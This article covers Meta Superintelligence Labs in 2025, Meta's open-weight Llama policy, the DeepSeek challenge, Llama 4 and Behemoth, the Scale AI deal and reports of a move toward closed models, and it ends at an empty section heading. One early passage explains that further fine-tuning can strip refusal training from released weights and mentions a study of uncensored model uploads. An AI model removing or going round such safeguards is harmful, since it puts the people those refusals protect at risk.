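# Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and the reported shift toward closed frontier models

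## What was Meta's position on open models before the new lab?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the AI division of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set up the division on June 30, 2025, and moved all of the company's AI research, model and product teams into it. Two weeks later, the New York Times reported that the division's leaders had discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest model in Meta's open Llama family, and building a closed model instead.

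Openness had set Meta apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally keep their most advanced models behind their own services. Fortune (2026) recounts that Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023 as its open alternative. Whether a closed model would break with that policy depends on what Meta had promised, which was less than its public campaign for open models suggested.

### What releasing the weights allows

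A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. A company that keeps a model closed runs it on computers it controls and lets people use it only through an app or a paid interface, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately and train it further on their own data, a process called fine-tuning.

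That freedom extends to the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests largely through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can undo that training. A developer also cannot recall a release, since copies sit on machines it does not control. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of altered models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found the same uploaders repackaging Western and Chinese models alike.

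Meta usually calls Llama "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because a strictly open-source licence puts no restrictions on use. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Llama 4's licence allows commercial use only by businesses with fewer than 700 million monthly users. Zuckerberg explained such a limit in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* episode of April 18, 2024, saying that if Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama through their cloud services, he wanted Meta to get a share of the revenue. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) applies a stricter test, under which even a model with the very permissive MIT licence is not truly open source if its developer withholds the training data.

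### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Meta adopted its open-model policy after an internal deadlock over Llama 2. The company hesitated because two earlier open releases had backfired and drawn criticism from scientists and US senators. Zuckerberg consulted supporters and opponents, then made the decision himself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled in Fortune (2024) that Zuckerberg said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, free for research and commercial use.

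A year later, in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that open models would bring the benefits of AI to more people and keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that open models would be safer because outsiders could examine them, and that Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them.

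Zuckerberg had made much of this argument three months earlier on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Patel pressed him on it. He said he worried less about AI being widely available than about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else. He compared AI safety to the security of open-source software, where many people inspect and attack a program and find its holes, and banks, hospitals and governments can all install the improved version. He argued that an attacker with a weaker AI would then have less success against defenders with a stronger one.

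Patel asked whether biological weapons work like that. Zuckerberg said he was not sure that everything did, and suggested that developers could try to leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. This is probably the weakest point in the safety argument, because defenders can copy a software patch almost at once but have no equally quick remedy for a population exposed to a new pathogen.

Meta also had business reasons to release its models openly. It had published the designs of its servers and data centers through its Open Compute Project. Much of the industry adopted them, suppliers produced in larger volumes, and Meta saved billions of dollars. Zuckerberg hoped for something similar with Llama. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply. He also wanted to avoid depending on other companies'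 models. Apple had repeatedly blocked features that Meta wanted to launch on phones, and he feared that a handful of AI companies could gain the same power.

*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reports a less flattering explanation from sceptics, who argue that Meta came late to AI and hoped to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. The two accounts are compatible. Both treat openness as serving Meta's interests in 2024, and those interests could change.

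### The conditions Meta attached

Zuckerberg told Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta would withhold a model if its capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract, but said the question was which harmful behaviors Meta would be unable to mitigate. He also conceded that bad actors would try to remove an open model's safeguards. Together, these two answers mean that an open model has a harder test to pass than a closed one, because some of Meta's mitigations will be removed after release.

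He also attached a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would release an entirely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He pointed out that Meta tends to open its infrastructure but keep its products, such as the code for Instagram, to itself. The decision would be trickier if the model became "more of the product itself", because releasing it would turn Meta's own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta was in that position yet, but a change in how it expected to make money would be enough to complicate the release of even a safe model.

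Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which findings would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence. The following month, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies around an international summit in Seoul. The resulting Frontier AI Framework of February 3, 2025, is Meta's most formal statement on when it would withhold a model.

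In the framework, Meta (2025) starts from catastrophes it wants to prevent, all in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. One is a fully automated break-in at a company with up-to-date defenses. Another is the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little skill. For each catastrophe, Meta describes "threat scenarios", which are essential steps toward it, and then sorts its models by how much they would help someone carry out such a step.

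| Risk level | Meta's test | Meta's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help towards a threat scenario | Release |
| High | The model helps significantly but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Do not release; limit access to a core research team and try to lower the risk |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development; limit access to a few experts |

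A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Openness, however, depends on the lower boundary, between moderate and high risk, and Meta put no number on it. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough for definitive measures, so experts assess the evidence and senior managers approve the result. Meta also assesses each model for the kind of release it has in mind, so in principle it could approve a model as a WhatsApp feature but not as a download.

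The Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but noted that Meta had already committed in Seoul to setting such limits. The Center mainly criticized Meta for considering only misuse by people and ignoring harm AI agents might cause.

Meta presented the framework as part of its open approach. "Open sourcing AI is not optional," the company wrote in the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), and in the framework itself it said it intended to keep releasing models openly. That stated intention does not oblige Meta to publish a model's weights. Neither does the instruction to "release" a moderate-risk model, because Meta's definition of release includes use inside its products. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta added loss of control over AI to the list of risks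 and replaced "uniquely enable" with the lower bar of "substantially contribute". Meta still praises the sharing of weights in the section on transparency but no longer says there that it intends to continue.

Meta's caution about open models was already more than a year old when Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took his statement as a possible sign of retreat from open source.

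### DeepSeek overtakes Llama

By the time Meta published the framework, a competitor had already overtaken the company in open models. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as the strongest open base model then available, especially in code and mathematics, and its chat version as comparable to the leading closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

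The cost drew as much attention as the quality. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million hours, about eleven times as many, on the superior H100 chip, with results comparable to V3's or worse. Some observers doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but even if the true figure were several times higher, V3 would still have needed less computing than Llama.

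On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Its MIT licence lacked Llama's limit on large companies, so DeepSeek was now ahead of Meta on openness as well.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), citing the technology outlet The Information, reported that Meta had assembled four "war rooms" of engineers in response to DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, two of them studied how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run. Another examined DeepSeek's training data, and the last considered how Meta might restructure its own models. Executives reportedly feared that the next Llama would not match DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had emerged as "the real open-source disrupter", a role that Meta had spent two years claiming for Llama.

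Llama stayed popular after it lost its technical lead. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model family, passed it in total downloads in September 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). DeepSeek, also Chinese, was strongest among the largest models, with 47% of tracked downloads of open models with more than 250 billion parameters. Researchers also shifted toward Chinese models, which made up 60.5% of open-weight use among scientific papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Developers still based about a tenth of new derivative models on Llama.

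### Llama 4 and the delay of Behemoth

Meta responded to DeepSeek on April 5, 2025, by releasing the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewing a third, Behemoth (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). All three used a "mixture of experts" design, which costs less to run because the model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Scout had 109 billion parameters and Maverick had 400 billion, with 17 billion active at a time in each. Behemoth had nearly two trillion, with 288 billion active.

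Behemoth was already in training by then, and Meta used it as a "teacher" for Maverick through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but it claimed the top position only among "non-reasoning models", a group that excluded R1 and o1. A little over three months after DeepSeek V3 came out, Meta claimed that Maverick's results in reasoning and coding were comparable to V3's, with less than half the active parameters.

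Within days, a dispute over a score overshadowed the release. Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported that that version ranked 32nd by April 12.

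That rank is fairly weak evidence of Maverick's quality. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models were often marginal and that some older systems ranked above widely used Claude models. The episode damaged Meta's credibility. In its defense, Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena had not specifically banned customized models. Meta had also labelled the version "experimental", but it had not explained that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

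*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) later identified more than a dozen private Meta variants on LMArena, with code names such as "kronus" and "polus", partly from the models' own answers about who had trained them. A company that tests many variants in private can publish the score of whichever one voters like best. LeCun went further in a January 2026 Financial Times interview, which The Decoder summarized, saying that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving Meta at the time and had other grievances against it, but his account agrees with LMArena's on this point.

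Meta, however, did not release Behemoth. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned internally to release it in April, at its first AI conference for developers, then moved the target to June and finally to the fall or later. According to RTÉ's summary, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a public release. These accounts came from unnamed people, and Meta did not comment. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, noted that the company had never publicly committed to a release date.

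The doubts that the Journal described concerned performance, not the dangers that the Frontier AI Framework covers. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, while Meta was planning about $72 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on AI. If LeCun's account is right, Zuckerberg had lost confidence too, and was so upset over the benchmarks that he "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group responsible for Llama.

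## How was Meta Superintelligence Labs put together?

While Meta's engineers struggled with Behemoth, Zuckerberg was asking outsiders for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. By the end of June 2025, Meta owned almost half of Scale, and Wang ran all of Meta's AI work.

### A call in April

In October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang told the story of their partnership on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang was in a staff meeting in April 2025 when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembered the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place.

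Wang's first advice to Zuckerberg was that Meta did not need many people. As Zuckerberg remembered it, "talent density is the thing that matters". Wang also advised him to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was ready to rebuild the team because Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4". He needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and Wang had impressed him for years.

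The two men gave this account a year and a half after the call, in the week that Meta released a new model, so they had some reason to make the partnership look well planned. Part of it matches what Zuckerberg wrote to staff in June 2025. He said he was forming a "small talent-dense effort", which is close to the advice he later attributed to Wang. The readiness to start from scratch is harder to confirm, because he promised more versions of Llama 4 in the same message.

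Wang's background was in business rather than research. He started Scale with Lucy Guo in 2016, at 19, and dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The company hired workers for tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photos, so that self-driving cars could learn to recognize them. It later supplied data for language models to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. Wang therefore knew the industry well, though he had not led the development of a frontier model (one about as capable as the best that exist).

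### The Scale AI deal

On June 12, 2025, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and that Wang would join its work on superintelligence. The price implies a value for the whole company:

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

Scale itself put its value at "over $29 billion". Some reports gave a slightly higher price, such as $14.8 billion in a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah (2025), but that would raise the implied value by only about $1 billion. Zuckerberg was originally willing to invest $5 billion, according to The Information, and Wang countered with $20 billion.

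Startups usually spend investments of this kind on growth, but Scale passed the money on to its shareholders and to employees with vested equity, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised it. The recipients also kept their remaining shares. Meta agreed to buy more of Scale's data services as well, but a good part of the $14.3 billion price was probably for Wang, since Meta was already a customer and it is hard to see a data supplier alone as worth that much to it.

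Meta's stake carried no votes, so the purchase did not require the review by US antitrust regulators that a controlling stake would have, Reuters explained. Meta had particular reason to be careful in June 2025 because it was awaiting a judge's decision in an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought against it in 2020. In Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*, David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, called the minority non-voting stake a smart choice that gave Meta "a lot of protection".

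Axios noted in *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) that US regulators may still investigate deals that do not transfer control, although they rarely have. One law they could use restricts people from holding senior positions at two competing companies, and Wang kept his seat on Scale's board after he joined Meta. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted regulators to investigate the investment and block it if it broke the law.

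Microsoft had already hired the leaders of Inflection AI without buying the startup, as Google had with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept. In the Inflection deal, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), investors got an immediate return while a smaller company kept operating. By contrast, Axios expected only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees to follow Wang.

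Meta may not have been a purely passive investor in Scale. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled Scale. The claim comes from a single unnamed person familiar with the terms, who was describing the deal before it closed. OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta* reported that a Scale spokesperson said Meta would have no voting power. Both statements could be true, but then one of Meta's most senior executives would control a company that held data from Meta's competitors.

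### What the deal cost Scale

The data that an AI developer orders can reveal what it is trying to build, so Scale's customers had reason to worry that Meta could learn their plans. Within a week of the announcement, Scale promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Wang would take no part in daily management, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included having directors withdraw from matters that might expose them to competitively sensitive information.

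These assurances did not keep Scale's largest customers. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported on June 19 that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, and cited a Reuters report that Google planned to do the same. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the company had already been winding down the relationship because it needed more specialized expertise. However, just after the deal was announced, OpenAI's chief financial officer had indicated that the company meant to keep working with Scale.

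In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 people, about 14% of its staff. Google and other large clients had halted projects by then, according to Business Insider reporting summarized in CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment*, which also mentioned questions about how Scale secured its training documents. Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang as interim chief executive, began moving the company toward applications and services, especially for government. By September it had a Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million, he said in an interview covered in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

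Scale continued in that direction under Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, whom it named permanent chief executive in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, wrote that the applications business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs, this time from the team that refines models for leading AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, put its full-time staff at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026. Scale survived the deal at nearly its former size, but it could no longer present itself as a neutral supplier to the industry.

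### The memo of June 30

Zuckerberg announced the new division to staff on June 30, 2025, in a memo that Fortune obtained and published in full. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

Meta Superintelligence Labs took in Meta's AI product teams, the teams that built the Llama models, and FAIR, the fundamental research group Meta founded in 2013. Zuckerberg added a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the whole division. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software-development site GitHub, joined to lead it with him and took charge of AI products and applied research. Friedman had been running an AI investment firm and advising Meta for a year.

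Zuckerberg said he was excited about the progress planned for Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that Meta was "committed to continuing to build out these models", which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. At the same time, the new lab would start research on a separate generation of models to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

Zuckerberg remained committed to Llama, but he had assigned frontier development to other people working on other models. He did not mention Behemoth in the memo or say whether Meta would release the new lab's models openly, although open release had been central to how he presented Meta's AI for two years. His silence on open release is weak evidence of a change of policy, since the memo was about staff and structure, but it meant that the new lab began without a stated commitment to openness.

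### Whom Meta hired

The memo named 11 recruits besides Wang and Friedman. Seven came from OpenAI.

| Previous employer | Recruits | Work that Zuckerberg credited to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | The "o-series" reasoning models; GPT-4o, including its voice and image features; synthetic training data |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Training, reasoning and coding for the Gemini models |
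| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | Inference, which means running a trained model for its users |
| Sesame, a voice-AI startup | Johan Schalkwyk | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |

Zuckerberg credited eight of the 11 hires with work on reasoning models, the area where Meta was furthest behind. Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had. Pobar came from Anthropic but had previously worked at Meta for 11 years.

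Zuckerberg had first tried to buy whole companies. Meta approached Safe Superintelligence, a startup run by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but he refused to sell, according to CNBC. Zuckerberg also discussed buying the AI search company Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. Those talks failed over price and strategy. Meta did recruit the investors Friedman and Daniel Gross, who ran the venture firm NFDG together. It reportedly put billions of dollars into Friedman's investment business to secure his move, and Gross joined the new division in July.

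Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, and Bloomberg reported that he met researchers at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Money did not persuade every candidate. The Wall Street Journal found that some doubted Meta's AI, worried about its reorganizations or saw a conflict between the new plan and LeCun's views. One person thought Zuckerberg's message was a hoax and didn't answer it for days.

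Zuckerberg could also offer researchers computing power. Palazzolo's *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve 'Simpler Things' Than Its Rivals* describes a July 2025 interview in which Zuckerberg implied that Meta could give each researcher more of it than other labs could. This would plausibly attract people whose experiments depend on scarce chips, and a small team would leave more computing power for each person.

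### What Meta paid them

Sam Altman, the chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, a figure that became famous. He was in a position to hear about offers to his own staff, but he was also trying to keep them, and he was talking about offers rather than signed contracts.

The New York Times later reported that Zuckerberg had offered employees of OpenAI and Google packages worth between $1 million and $100 million. The upper figure matches Altman's, but the claim is more modest because a pay package in the industry normally includes salary and shares earned over several years, while a signing bonus is a reward for joining. The low end of the range also means that many candidates were offered far less than $100 million. Neither account establishes what any of the 11 people in the memo accepted.

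Meta's guidance to investors is better evidence of the hiring's total effect on its costs, although it contains no individual salaries. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2025, Meta said it expected pay to be the second-largest cause of higher expenses in 2026, after infrastructure, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. It pointed to the full-year cost of the AI specialists it had hired in 2025. That is a large effect for one round of hiring at a company with tens of thousands of employees. In the same quarter, Meta recorded $15.1 billion of equity investments in private companies, including its stake in Scale, compared with $17 billion of spending on capital projects.

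### Reorganization, cuts and departures

In August 2025, less than two months after the memo, Meta divided the labs into four groups. Wang took direct charge of TBD Lab, the small team that builds the new large models. Friedman led Products and Applied Research. FAIR continued as the research group, and MSL Infra ran the computing systems the others needed.

Two months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, the New York Times reported on October 22. The labs had about 3,000 employees that year, so the cuts removed roughly a sixth to a fifth of them. If a staff memo copied onto the anonymous notes page invest24 is genuine, Meta wanted the division to move faster, planned to keep hiring AI specialists, and was helping most of the affected employees look for other jobs in the company. The cuts fit the advice Wang had given in April. Zuckerberg had set up a small elite team, but inside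 a division of thousands of people, most of whom had been working on the earlier plan.

LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist and a co-founder of FAIR, left in November 2025 to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He had long argued that large language models could reason and plan only in a "very superficial, approximate way", while Meta was now spending billions of dollars on specialists in those models. FAIR already had a new director, Rob Fergus, who had returned from Google that spring.

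By then the financial stakes went well beyond salaries. Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it forecast up to $135 billion for the year, an increase that Fortune (2026) attributed largely to AI infrastructure and talent. By October the expected range was $130 billion to $145 billion, around twice the 2025 figure. These totals cover the whole company, not just the labs. Even so, Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times at an executive meeting in Hawaii at the end of 2025 to tell him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be very bad for Meta's finances.

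The reorganization spread to the rest of Meta in 2026. After the company cut 8,000 jobs, Zuckerberg admitted in June that it had made mistakes in its shift to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026). He also tried to reassure the remaining staff that their jobs were stable, while planning further investment in AI.

The labs continued to recruit, and Luke Metz, a prominent researcher, joined in August 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and gone back to OpenAI earlier that year. Wang was still chief AI officer in late November 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported his warning that humanity could lose control of the technology Zuckerberg had hired him to build.

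## What was reported in July 2025, and how did Meta answer?

In his June 30 memo, Zuckerberg did not tell staff whether the new lab would release its models openly. On July 14, 2025, the New York Times reported that some of the lab's leaders had considered abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta answered that its position on open source had not changed. This was true of its formal commitments, but by the end of the month Zuckerberg was giving a reason for withholding models that was hard to reconcile with what he had argued a year earlier.

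### Talk of "de-investing" in Llama

Llama's future was already in doubt before the memo. The Times reported on June 27 that Zuckerberg, product chief Chris Cox and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth had privately discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using models from OpenAI or Anthropic instead. *Meta's Tumultuous AI Era May Leave Llama Behind* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Meta had made no final decision, and that a spokesperson told the Times that company officials "remain fully committed to developing Llama" and planned several more releases that year. The Decoder's *Zuckerberg considered external AI systems as Meta faces setbacks* adds that Zuckerberg had raised concerns about falling behind in AI.

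Using a competitor's model, unlike building a closed one, would have made Meta dependent on other AI companies, which Zuckerberg had hoped to avoid by developing Llama. The June report still helps in judging the July one because it described Zuckerberg himself as part of the discussions. If it was right, he was already willing to consider making Llama much less important.

### The report of July 14

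In the Times article, Eli Tan cited "two people with knowledge of the matter" who said that a small group of the lab's top members, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favor of a closed model. The discussion took place the week before the article, in the new division's second week. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes the central passage in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*.

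According to Investing.com's summary, *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because it performed poorly in internal tests. The teams working on it stopped running new tests after Zuckerberg announced the new division. Investing.com also reported that the talks were preliminary and that any change would need Zuckerberg's approval.

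Testing had already stopped, but the closed model was only under discussion. Some coverage blurred this difference. For example, the Analytics India Magazine headline *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* presented a discussion as a plan. The idea also combined two decisions that Meta could have made separately, since it could have scrapped a disappointing Behemoth and still published the weights of its replacement.

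Two other outlets reported something similar. The Information wrote on the same day that some leaders, including Wang, had suggested that Meta should not open-source its best models. This is broader than the Times's claim, which concerned only one model. Two weeks later, CNBC's *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings* (2025) reported that executives and the lab's prominent recruits were questioning the open strategy. It said they had also considered skipping Behemoth's release and developing a more powerful proprietary model.

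The Times and CNBC both relied on unnamed people, possibly some of the same ones, so their reports may not be independent. Siegler suspected that insiders were leaking the story to press Meta to keep its models open. That is a guess, but people who opposed a move to closed models did have a reason to publicize it. Meta did not deny in its statement that the discussion took place. It is fairly safe to conclude that the discussion happened, but much less clear how close the group came to a recommendation.

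### Meta's answers

A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it planned to continue "releasing leading open source models". The spokesperson added that Meta had not released everything it had developed in the past and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models".

*Meta May Rethink Open Source AI Strategy Amid Behemoth Delays* pointed out that the spokesperson's statement did not settle whether Meta would release Behemoth. The spokesperson also did not mention Llama, although Meta had defended it by name in June. Meta could keep its promise of "leading" open models and still close its strongest model, because a model can lead other open models without being Meta's best.

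Zuckerberg addressed the subject himself on July 30 in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that people should share in its benefits as broadly as possible. He said it would also raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not mention open source anywhere else in the letter. In 2024 he had presented open models as the way to spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from controlling it, but in the letter he described a personal AI that Meta would deliver to billions of people through its own products.

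Zuckerberg did not specify the safety concerns. One of them, according to Nolan, was the possibility that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But Zuckerberg used those words in a later passage about the purposes superintelligence might serve, not about a danger of publishing a model's weights.

On Meta's earnings call the same day, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and higher returns on its infrastructure. The official transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), records his reply: "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this." He said he expected Meta to remain a leader in open source and to keep some of its work closed, as it always had.

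He then said that some models were becoming so big that most other people could not practically use them, so Meta had to "wrestle" with whether sharing such a model was useful or was "really just primarily helping competitors". He also said that "real superintelligence" was approaching and that it brought a different set of safety concerns.

Another analyst, Ronald Josey of Citi, asked how the next generation of models would help Meta's assistant, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg declined to discuss the roadmap in detail and talked about moving from Llama 4 to Llama 4.1. In his prepared remarks he had reported good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 without mentioning Behemoth. He could easily have said in his answer that Behemoth was still coming, but he did not, although this does not prove that Meta had dropped it.

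### Was the position really "unchanged"?

Zuckerberg had addressed the same three questions in 2024, on the Dwarkesh Podcast and in his open letter.

| Question | Zuckerberg's answer in 2024 | His answer in July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will Meta release every model? | He had not committed to that | Meta never had and would not in future |
| When might safety prevent a release? | If a model's capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible | As superintelligence approaches, Meta must choose carefully |
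| When might business prevent a release? | If releasing the model no longer helped Meta | If a very large model would mainly help competitors |

The first answer stayed the same, and the safety condition was not new either. The Hans India's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Superintelligence Within Reach, But Openness Will Be Selective* quoted Zuckerberg's earlier version of the condition after the new letter.

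By July 2025, he thought Meta was closer to the exceptions. He had treated them as hypothetical in 2024, but now he spoke of trends that were already under way.

Zuckerberg's view of competitors seems to have changed most. In 2024 he had argued, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", unlike for companies that sold access to closed models. Under that argument, Meta had little to fear if competitors used its models. A year later, he gave helping competitors as one reason Meta might keep a model closed. He could fairly say that this fit his earlier condition that a release had to help Meta, but he was now much less confident that it would.

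The point about size is also less of a continuation than he suggested. Llama 3.1 405B was already too big for most people to run, and Meta released it anyway. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters:

2,000 billion ÷ 405 billion ≈ 4.9

A model five times as large would have had fewer users, most of them probably companies with big data centers. These companies are also the most likely to compete with Meta, so the argument about size depends heavily on the argument about competition.

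Siegler rejected the word "unchanged". He compared Meta's statement to "Oceania had always been at war with Eastasia", a line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the government rewrites the past to suit its current policy. He argued that a closed model from the new lab would be a massive change from Meta's 2024 strategy, though perhaps the right one. He expected Meta to close its most advanced models and release older and smaller ones selectively.

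Meta's spokesperson said the company had always withheld some models but gave no examples. If those models were minor or experimental, they are a poor precedent for withholding the best one. Meta had used its flagship models, including Llama 3.1 405B, to argue for openness, so Siegler was right that closing the flagship would reverse the strategy, even though it would break no promise.

Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* suggested that the pursuit of superintelligence could lead Meta to play down open source. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* said the policy was changing, under the heading "From open source to locked down", though Zuckerberg had not announced that he would close any particular model. Quartz saw a split between Zuckerberg and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who kept promoting open models on social media.

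After the August reorganization, Meta staff were still debating whether to abandon open source, according to a Business Insider report cited in EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures*. Meta later mixed open and proprietary releases, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes.

### Why might Meta want a closed model?

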